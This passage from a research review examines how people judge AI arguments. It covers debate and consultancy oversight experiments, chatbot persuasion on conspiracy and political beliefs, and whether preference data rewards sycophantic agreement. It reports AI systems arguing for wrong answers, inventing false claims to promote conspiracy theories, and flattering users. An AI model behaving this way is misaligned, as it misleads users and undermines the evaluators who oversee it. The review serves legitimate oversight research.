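| Consultant wrong | 73 of 90 (81.1%) | 71 of 140 (50.7%) | 30.4 points |
| Difference | 8.5 points | 24.0 points | |

Judges were 30 points more likely to end up siding with a wrong consultant if it had argued for what they already believed. The gap was similar for judges with mainstream views (30 points) and sceptical views (33 points). Agreement also seems to have made judges less sensitive to the quality of the case, though this result is much less certain. Judges were 8.5 points more likely to side with a correct consultant than a wrong one when it agreed with them, compared with 24 points when it disagreed. In signal detection terms, judges clearly set a lower bar for consultants who agreed with them, but the difference in their ability to tell correct consultants from wrong ones (a d′ of 0.38 when the consultant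 agreed and 0.65 when it disagreed) could easily be chance.

Judges finished 179 sessions with a wrong answer. In 73 of these, the consultant had supported a mistake the judge had already made (false confirmation). In 71, the consultant had talked the judge out of a correct answer. In the other 35, the judge rejected a correct consultant or dropped a correct answer that the consultant had supported. Persuasion therefore accounted for about as many final errors as agreement did, but unlike agreement, it added errors that the judges had not already made.

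Half of the judges who started with the correct answer abandoned it after about 11 minutes with an AI that argued against it. Higher initial confidence helped a little. Across all the consultancy sessions, judges with low initial confidence abandoned 41% of their correct answers, and those with high confidence abandoned 27%.

The 30-point difference is an imperfect measure of bias. On a true-or-false claim, a consultant arguing for the wrong answer contradicts only the judges who are right. Those judges may have known more about the claim, which would have given them good reason to resist. The researchers could not randomise what people believed, and they had no sessions without an AI for comparison. Judges dropped 10% of their correct answers even when the consultant argued for those answers, so some of the switching probably had little to do with persuasion. Splitting the sessions by belief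 also leaves only 40 to 76 in each cell, and the same 68 people produced all of them.

It is also unclear how much the judges' strong beliefs affected these results. The mainstream judges started at 63% accuracy and the sceptical ones at 59%, so a person's general view of the pandemic barely predicted how accurately they would judge a particular claim. Even a roughly correct general view can mislead. For example, someone who believes in masks may be reluctant to accept the true claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. The table measures agreement with the judge's first answer, which may have been a guess rather than a strong belief.

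### Adding an opponent

In another 448 sessions, judges followed a debate between two copies of GPT-4o and could question both. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, which was ten points higher than judges' accuracy after consultancy.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first, wrong at the end | 85 of 275 (31%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Wrong at first, right at the end | 79 of 173 (46%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |

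Debate halved the rate at which judges gave up correct answers, but judges corrected wrong ones no more often. When Rahman and colleagues divided judges by initial confidence, judges at every level gave up fewer correct answers in debate, while the differences in how often they corrected wrong ones were not significant at any level. For readers worried that evaluators will hold on to false beliefs, this result is less encouraging than the ten-point gain suggests.

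Judges corrected 75% of their mistakes when a consultant argued for the truth, but only 19% when it argued for the mistake. Debate falls between the two because the judge always hears both a case for the truth and a case for the mistake. Judges learn less from debate than from an honest consultant, but they are misled much less than by a dishonest one.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of sessions with a right consultant and 37% with a wrong one. If they had behaved the same way with a consultant that was right 70% of the time, their overall accuracy would have been about 70%, the same as in debate. With a better consultant than that, they would have been more accurate than in debate. This calculation is rough because people would probably treat a more reliable consultant differently.

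*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. But the AI in a consultancy argues for the wrong answer half the time, which everyday chatbots don't usually do. Researchers therefore also use "open consultancy", in which the AI argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with a form of consultancy in which the consultant doesn't have to defend wrong answers.

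Debate improved how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancy. After hearing from a consultant, they scored worse than if they had said 50% every time, which would score 0.25. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a consultancy became about 20 points more confident on average, twice the increase among those who stayed wrong in a debate.

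Debate looked more helpful for mainstream judges, who were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Sceptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate, which was not statistically significant. A direct test found no significant difference in benefit between the groups (p = 0.13), so these results don't show that debate helps only mainstream judges. The groups finished debates with almost the same accuracy, 71% and 69%. They differed mainly in consultancy, where mainstream judges lost 36% of their correct answers and sceptical judges lost 25%. Perhaps people who distrust official advice are also warier of a confident AI, but the study did not test this.

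A more serious problem is that Rahman and colleagues didn't assign people to debate or consultancy at random. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges also had more practice by then. They didn't seem to know much more about COVID-19, since they started at 63% accuracy, but careful and experienced judges would be harder to talk out of a correct answer. Some of debate's advantage may therefore be due to the judges' care and experience.

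A later experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), also recorded judges' beliefs before the debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which suggests that debate can correct some mistaken beliefs. According to the paper, the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but accuracy there rose only from 50.6% to 58.4%, and the p-value of 1.0 means there is no real evidence of carry-over. The experiment compared people with their own earlier answers rather than with a separate baseline group, so it can't show how many would have changed their minds without the debate.

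### Giving a model the judges' beliefs

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o act as the judge. In some runs they told it to play a particular participant and gave it that person's age, politics, education, religion, and answers to questions such as whether vaccines are safe and whether hydroxychloroquine works.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona, known to the debaters | 78.5% |
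| GPT-4o with a persona, unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, without a persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |

It is surprising that telling a model to hold someone's beliefs, including false ones, would make it more accurate than either that person or the same model without a persona. The results give little support for using such judges to predict how people with different beliefs would react to an argument. After debates, GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the person it was imitating 66.1% of the time, slightly less often than it did without a persona (67.9%). Two judges with these levels of accuracy would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. In consultancy, however, the personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

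The accuracy of these judges is also hard to interpret. GPT-4o's training data probably included a good deal about COVID-19, so the model may already have been able to answer some of the questions. A persona might have changed how it used that information, and we would learn nothing from such a change about how beliefs affect people.

### Believing that the AI is usually right

Recchia and colleagues studied 106 freelancers who had little idea of the answers to most of their 48 questions but believed that GPT-4 was usually right. After seeing GPT-4's answers and spending about 20 minutes researching each question, or about 16 hours each in total, the freelancers were 73% to 74% accurate. They would have scored 75%, the same as GPT-4, by accepting all of its answers.

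The researchers gave half the participants extra guidance. For each answer, GPT-4 wrote six questions that might help show whether the answer was right, such as what exactly "klaku" means, a Lojban word it had translated as crying. People with the guidance got 73% of the questions right and people without it got 74%, not a significant difference. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with guidance did slightly worse (72% against 74%). That difference disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers changed the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

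The guidance was not very good. Experts reviewed it for the 12 questions the AI got wrong and thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Participants with guidance moved as far towards the AI's wrong answers as those without it, but less far towards its right ones. So the guidance made them a little more doubtful of the AI when it was right.

Ten other people who did the same research without seeing any AI answers also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answers may have pulled the scores of both strong and weak participants towards the AI's own accuracy. That would weaken oversight, because the strong participants are the ones who might have caught the AI's mistakes. But ten people is a very small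 group, and they were recruited outside the randomised experiment.

Over the whole procedure, the 106 participants multiplied their odds on the AI's answer by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people who could not look anything up chatted freely with GPT-3.5, which was also right on 75% of the questions. They multiplied their odds on its answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong, and by 3.8 on average. Someone who knows only that an adviser is right three times in four should multiply her odds by three, so participants trusted the AI only somewhat more than its record justified.

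That experiment also showed how people reject wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant ended up right although the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the AI had changed its answer and argued for the correct one. In 40, participants had got the AI to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from what it told them, or both. Looking for contradictions is a sensible way to check a model like GPT-3.5, but it won't catch mistakes that are consistent with one another.

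Half of the 192 participants also read an argument for each answer before chatting, much like a one-round debate. They moved less towards the AI's answer and were right more often when it was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly better than the other half's 69%, and the AI alone scored 75%. As in the COVID-19 debates, hearing both sides seems to have helped most when one adviser would have misled the judge.

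### Is this confirmation bias?

Recchia and colleagues attribute the freelancers' growing confidence in the AI's wrong answers to confirmation bias. Many freelancers had treated a failure to find evidence against an answer as evidence for it, which is reasonable in itself. Suppose a person is 75% confident in an answer, and her research would expose 30% of wrong answers and never make her doubt a right one. If she finds nothing against the answer, Bayes' rule raises her confidence to 81%. She should become more confident in every answer she fails to refute, including some that are wrong.

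Her average confidence in wrong answers should still fall, from 75% to 57%, because she would reject 30% of them outright and have 81% confidence in the other 70%. The fall does not depend on these particular numbers. Anyone with an accurate idea of what their research can reveal will, on average, lose confidence in false answers as they learn more. The freelancers gained confidence in false answers, so something did go wrong.

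They may have looked mainly for support, or given it too much weight when they found it. A long answer with a wrong conclusion usually contains many true statements, and each one a person verifies can make the whole answer seem more credible. The first wave's instructions may have encouraged this by telling people who finished early to spend the remaining time verifying specific claims in the AI's answer. But people in the second wave, who did not get that instruction, also became more confident in wrong answers.

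Participants may instead have overestimated their own research. Someone who thinks 20 minutes online would expose nearly any mistake will take finding none as strong evidence that an answer is right, and she could make this error even about an answer she had no wish to defend. The web may also have been misleading on these questions. GPT-4 learned from much of the same material, so where it was wrong, an honest search may also have tended to lead people to the wrong answer. If the ten people who never saw the AI's answers also grew more confident in the same wrong answers as they searched, that could support this explanation, but the published results don't break this down.

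A better test would use the same questions and randomise which answer the AI defends. If research makes people more confident in whichever answer they saw first, they are showing confirmation bias. If research leads both groups towards the same wrong answer, the evidence they found is misleading. Until someone runs this test, the initial move towards the AI's answer is best described as trust in the source, much of it reasonable, and the further rise in confidence after research as a mistake whose cause is uncertain.

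The researchers' practical concern holds whatever the mistake is called. An evaluator who can guess a model's answer can be influenced by it without seeing it. They give the example of someone who has to determine whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it says it is aligned with human values. She probably already knows that the model is very capable and usually right about other things, and her employer may hope for a good result. She therefore starts with a belief that favours the model, even if her method never shows her its answer.

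### Doing well without checking the reasons

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than the model alone or people without its help. The influential experiment seemed to show that ordinary people could supervise a model by talking to it. Bowman's team suggested that participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

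Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found a less impressive explanation for part of the result. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, they sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they did best on questions where they sent none. The gap in messages was wider in a replication with a better model (3.6 against 5.8).

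A person can do well without judging any arguments if she answers the questions she knows and copies the model on the rest. Suppose she knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and would get 55% right alone by guessing on the others. If a model gets 65% right, and its mistakes are unrelated to what she knows, this strategy gives her 79%. If the model improves to 95%, she gets 97%, only two points more than the model alone, and once the model correctly answers every question she can, she adds nothing. She also can't notice the model's mistakes on questions she can't answer, where people most need oversight.

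The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Harder questions probably lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers whatever strategy people use, so the transcripts cannot show that longer conversations did any harm or that short ones involved no thought. The pattern was also absent from the study's other test, which gave people five minutes to answer questions about stories too long to read in that time. They could rarely have known the answers in advance, and they sent about 4.5 messages whether they answered correctly or not. Some of them may have benefited from questioning the model.

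For the MMLU questions, though, the strategy would mean that prior belief largely decided whose answer people used, since they kept their own if they had one and took the model's if they didn't. That works when people can accurately judge what they know, but it also leads them to keep wrong answers they are confident in.

### General attitudes to AI

People also differ in how much they trust AI before they see any particular system. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, which let them choose where to put the errors. Each person saw ten tables with a suggested value for each, and marked each value correct or incorrect. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI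 and automation.

People with less favourable attitudes missed fewer of the errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct values. Their attitudes predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. The task had objective answers and participants had no reason to hold any opinion about a company's emissions, so the result is about trust in the source rather than agreement with a conclusion.

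Whether scepticism makes people more accurate depends on how often the AI is wrong. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, and four of those contained an error. At that error rate, a hypothetical sceptic who catches 70% of errors but also rejects 30% of correct values would be 70% accurate, while an enthusiast who catches 60% and rejects 20% would be 69% accurate. If the AI made errors in only 10% of cases, the sceptic would still score 70%, but the enthusiast would score 78%. So the study gives good evidence that sceptics reject more suggestions, but weaker evidence that they are better at judging which ones to reject.

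The first three suggestions were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how they treated the other seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have had firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each table afresh. Many may also have missed the early errors, since nobody told them which suggestions were wrong. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no meaningful effect either.

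How often participants caught errors depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. In one table the AI's value was correct, but seeing why required understanding a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

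## Do people resist AI arguments that contradict what they believe?

In most experiments, people move towards the AI's position even when it contradicts what they believe. This is surprising if people look hard for flaws in arguments against their beliefs, because a chatbot should then have little success with someone who is sure of a falsehood, and might even make her surer. The best-known of these experiments tested belief in conspiracy theories, which psychologists had long treated as nearly immune to evidence.

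### Arguing with believers in conspiracies

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each theory into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Those who rated it 50 or higher then talked with the AI for three rounds, or about eight minutes. The AI argued against the theory in the treatment group, where it could respond to the evidence each person had given, and discussed an unrelated topic in the control group.

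In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and 27% of the treatment group ended below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. In the second experiment, belief fell by 12.3 points more in the treatment group. Belief had not rebounded significantly after ten days or two months. The effect was smaller for people who said the theory was important to their view of the world, but belief still fell by about six points among those who gave the highest importance rating.

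These figures come from the original paper, which has since needed correction. *Science* issued an expression of concern in 2026. According to Meagan Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected dataset that Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted in September 2026 still shows a reduction of about 20%. Political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

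### Backfire and parallel updating

Nyhan had earlier helped make the opposite result famous. In his 2010 study with Jason Reifler, conservatives who read a correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the invasion, a reaction called the backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and none backfired. Guess and Coppock also found no backlash in their survey experiments.

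Alexander Coppock describes many survey experiments in his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) in which people on opposite sides of an issue read the same information and changed their views in the same direction, by similar and usually small amounts. They still disagreed afterwards because they had started far apart.

People with opposing views can both move in the direction an argument supports and still let their prior beliefs bias how they judge it. Suppose a believer is 75% confident in a claim, a doubter is 25% confident, and both read an argument that should halve their odds that the claim is true. If they judged the argument fairly, their confidence would fall to 60% and 14%. If the believer underrates it and divides her odds by only 1.5, while the doubter overrates it and divides his by 3, their confidence falls to 67% and 10%.

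The size of the movements is more informative. In this example, the fair believer moves 15 points and the fair doubter 11, while the biased believer moves 8 and the biased doubter 15. If both moved 11 points, the believer would have divided her odds by about 1.7 and the doubter his by 2. To the extent that opinions behave like probabilities, the similar movements Coppock found are consistent with a mild bias but not a large one.

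### What changed people's minds

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conspiracy conversations at a time to find out why they worked. The table shows the main versions from their first experiment, which had 1,290 participants.

| Version | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Original conversation | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
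| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 points |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 points |

Only the last version, in which the AI still said the theory was false but relied on stories and appeals to feeling, was clearly weaker. Participants were therefore responding mainly to the AI's reasons, not just deferring to its verdict. The comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, though, so they may have missed a smaller reduction from warning people about the AI's aim.

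People's opinion of the source also mattered. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found larger effects among people who trusted AI more, although those with low trust still changed their beliefs by about 11 points. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found similar reductions when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* concludes that chatbots work even though people know they are AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that an AI arguing against economic misconceptions was less persuasive to people when they saw it as politically biased.

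Many people also resisted the AI's arguments, which is not visible in the averages. In the first *Just the Facts* experiment, excluding people who saw the version without evidence, 1,058 people explained their reaction to the AI. Of these, 474 (45%) had not lowered their belief at all. Their complaints included shallow answers, too little evidence and bias in the AI.

Those who did change their minds had responded to evidence, but they may not have checked whether it was true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue for or against it. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. An automated fact-check found that 23% of the AI's claims for the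 theories were false, compared with 4.5% of its claims against them, yet participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger. Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so they may have mildly preferred arguments that fit their beliefs, but the two sets of arguments also differed in content.

When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate information, its arguments for the theories raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its arguments against them still lowered it by 11. The arguments against the theories did better by comparison once the AI could no longer invent evidence. Before that, participants had not caught enough of its false claims to make much difference.

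### Political opinions

Chatbots can also persuade people on questions where party loyalty might make them resist. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested AIs that argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, reports that short chats moved voters towards the candidate they liked less. In the American experiment, the effect was strongest when the AI supported someone the participant had opposed, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai. This is partly because committed supporters are already near the top of the scale and can't move much higher. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect did not depend on hiding its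 aim.

The AIs persuaded mostly with facts and evidence, some of it wrong. In all three countries, those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran much larger experiments, with 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. An AI told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. But the training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When told to supply information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Conversations lasted about nine minutes on average, which would leave some 20 seconds to read, check and reply to each claim.

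About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, a smaller share than for conspiracy beliefs. The researchers also assigned the AI's position regardless of each participant's views. Their averages therefore include people who already agreed with the AI, and provide less evidence about resistance than the conspiracy studies do.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports another political experiment, in which 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue they cared about with a chatbot. The chatbot played a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. Disagreement did not detectably change participants' positions, even when the chatbot played a member of their own party. The disagreement did change their feelings about the parties, but nearly all of these effects had disappeared a month later.

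### Advice that leans towards the user

People usually consult a chatbot for advice rather than debate, and the chatbot tends to favour whatever they are already inclined to do. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether this pushes people further towards that choice. In the study, 1,510 Americans each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest, how much to give a stranger, or what earnings to predict for a company. They said which way they were leaning, then decided either immediately or after chatting with an AI for up to four minutes.

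Chatting with the AI brought people with opposite leanings closer together, even though the AI was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the person's leaning. On average, their decisions differed by 1.03 standard deviations without a chat and by about 0.81 with one, a reduction of about a fifth. Of 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would grow.

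Some of the narrowing may be an artefact of random switching. Three decisions had only two options, and when people switch between two options at random, the groups automatically move closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with participants' stated certainty, the narrowing fell from about 0.21 to 0.13. But random switching cannot explain all the results, because people who chatted also did better on questions with a correct answer.

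Instructing a second version of the AI to help people feel confident in their leaning raised the supporting share to 77%. The gap then barely narrowed, but it did not grow. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, and are misled only when there is more than they are used to. People who used AI at least weekly did converge more than others. The ordinary AI also raised many opposing considerations, unlike the AI in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle that was set to fit people's guesses, which gave them no evidence that those guesses were wrong.

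The study also provides a rough test of whether people discount unwelcome arguments, in which case arguments against their leaning should influence them less than arguments for it. The two had about equal influence. Supporting arguments had slightly more, but the difference was inconclusive (p = 0.09). The comparison is only correlational, because what the AI said depended partly on what the participant had written.

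### Strength, topic and length

The strength of people's beliefs explains less of the difference between studies than one might expect. Participants in the 30 decisions had only a leaning, formed a moment earlier, while many conspiracy believers were nearly certain, yet both groups shifted their views. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, initial confidence made no detectable difference. How important a belief is to someone may matter more. The AI lowered belief by 9.8 points among people who considered the theory very important and by 14.7 points among the rest. That difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the same direction as the 2024 result. People who had found earlier counterarguments weak also shifted their views less.

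AI arguments can also change beliefs about political topics or topics tied to identity. In the 2024 experiments, belief in theories such as fraud in the 2020 presidential election fell by 10.6 points. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, report reductions in beliefs with deep ties to religious and ethnic prejudice. The kind of disagreement may matter more than the topic. Kim and colleagues' chatbot played a partisan with an opinion, and a person's position on an issue such as tariffs depends partly on values that evidence cannot refute. In the conspiracy theory experiments, the AI's task was to refute factual claims. Conlon and Schwardmann still caution that sycophantic advice may have worse effects on subjects tied to identity, since most of the decisions they studied were not.

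Longer conversations are more persuasive in some experiments but not in others. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, a single message tailored to the person's own evidence had about 79% of the full conversation's effect. Conlon and Schwardmann found no link between how long people chatted and how far they converged.

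The amount of information does not fully explain how persuasive the AI is either. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each extra factual claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the shorter replies in the conspiracy experiment, which contained 8.5 fewer claims per conversation, should have been about 2.6 points less persuasive than the longer ones. They were at least as effective. One good answer to the reason a person gives for her belief may persuade her more than several facts she didn't ask about.

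### Changing one's mind and checking the reasons

Most of these studies measured how much people changed their views. There is much less evidence on selective scrutiny and disconfirmation bias, which concern how people examine an argument as they reach a conclusion.

| Study | Movement against prior view | Evidence about checking |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues (2024) | 12 to 17 points more than control | No direct measure |
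| *Just the Facts* | 11 to 15 points | Written explanations, but the question depended on whether belief had fallen |
| Costello, Pelrine and colleagues | Participants began unsure | Ratings of the arguments' strength |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Not separated from movement among those who agreed | Researchers checked the AI's claims |
| Kim and colleagues | None detected | Quality of participants' deliberation |
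| Conlon and Schwardmann | Gap narrowed by a fifth | Influence of supporting and opposing arguments |

None of these experiments was designed to compare how long people spend on welcome and unwelcome AI arguments, how many objections they raise, or how many errors they find. Edwards and Smith measured time and objections using ordinary written arguments, and found that people spent longer on unwelcome arguments and raised more objections to them. This is compatible with the conspiracy results, because a believer may search hard for objections and still change her mind if the AI has good answers to them. An AI that has read her evidence can also answer some objections before she raises them.

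The conclusion that the conspiracy believers heard was also usually true, so they benefited from being persuaded, unlike the judges in Rahman and colleagues' study who abandoned correct answers.

People can also become much less confident in a belief without rejecting it. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after the full conversation, but 77% of the participants who started above 50 still ended at 50 or above. If asked to mark the AI's answer right or wrong, most would presumably still have marked it wrong.

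## Do raters' beliefs push preference data towards confirming falsehoods?

Raters tend to choose the response that agrees with the user, at least in some of the datasets developers use for training. It is much less clear whether they do so because they share the user's belief, since almost nobody has recorded what raters believe about the claims they judge.

### Evidence that raters reward agreement

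The best-known evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The researchers, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, sampled 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference data that Anthropic had collected from crowd workers. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A Bayesian logistic regression then estimated how much each feature had influenced the crowd workers' choices:

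P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if response B does, and 0 if they don't differ. Each α is the weight of that feature. The formula is the same as for reward models, except that a weighted sum of nameable features replaces the gap between two scores. The regression is "Bayesian" because it started from the assumption that every weight was near zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, and departed from it only as far as the data required.

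The regression predicted the crowd workers' choices 71.3% of the time on pairs it had not seen, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors that a response would be chosen, though not always the best. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen.

No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. If two responses were otherwise alike, the one that matched the user's beliefs would win at most about 56% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.24 points in a reward model's score.

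The feature was also broader than its name suggests, covering the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, whether stated or implied. A response that gives a vegetarian meat-free recipes or confirms a user's correct sum would count as a match, and raters should choose such responses. The regression adjusted for truthfulness only as GPT-4 judged it, so some of the apparent reward for agreement may have been a reward for being right.

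Sharma and colleagues studied false beliefs directly, using 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and from a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 suggested the rest. In each test, a fictional user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The possible replies either corrected the user or convincingly agreed.

The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred replies that agreed with a user's misconception over bare corrections 95% of the time. The agreeing replies were detailed and the bare corrections gave no explanation, so this figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, though for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time.

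Crowd workers without internet access then compared the explained corrections with the agreeing replies. Five people judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

These crowd workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and nobody asked whether the workers shared them. A worker who chose the false reply might have already believed it, found it persuasive, or liked how kindly it treated the user. Persuasion is plausible because the researchers had used a reward model to select each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts.

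The pattern across difficulty levels doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Claude 2 set the levels by estimating how likely each misconception was to be true. A misconception that seems plausible to a model trained on human writing probably seems plausible to people too, so more of the workers may have shared the hard ones. But workers would also have known less about the hard ones, which would have made them easier to persuade.

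### Agreement that the user deserves

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with correct claims from agreement with incorrect ones. They used a version of Google's Gemini to identify the claims users had made, give each one a label such as valid, invalid or contested, and then rate each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

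They applied this to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare the answers of two models. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four responses, and the researchers split these choices into pairs. The last row of the table leaves out pairs in which both responses were equally agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
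|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin (more minus less) | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Raters' preference for the more agreeable response, ties excluded | 59% | 59% | 52% |

The 59% figures are close to the 56% that the earlier regression implied, although they don't adjust for other differences between the responses. The margins also varied with the kind of claim the user made.

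| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters favoured agreement much more when the user was right than when the user made an invalid moral claim, as a developer would want. This weakens the argument that raters who prefer agreement must be teaching models to flatter. In Chatbot Arena, however, raters favoured agreement most when the user made an invalid moral claim, the case where agreement does the most harm. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable response to such claims.

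Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted inappropriate agreement, in which a response fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. Preferred responses did this more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They interpret these small margins as a sign that the preference for agreement weakens when agreement is unwarranted.

The margins are small partly because both responses behaved alike in 80% to 87% of pairs. When only one response agreed with the user where it should have corrected them, raters chose it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. In the first two datasets, this preference was only a little weaker than raters' preference for agreeable responses in general.

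Ties also distort the comparison between valid and invalid claims. Among American annotators in Community Alignment, the margin in favour of agreement was 10.1 points for invalid factual claims and 3.4 for valid ones, but most pairs about valid claims were ties. With ties left out, these annotators chose the more agreeable response 60% of the time when the claim was invalid and 59% when it was valid. The 60% figure is based on only about 125 choices, so it could easily be off by several points, but there is no sign here that the annotators distinguished between valid and invalid claims.

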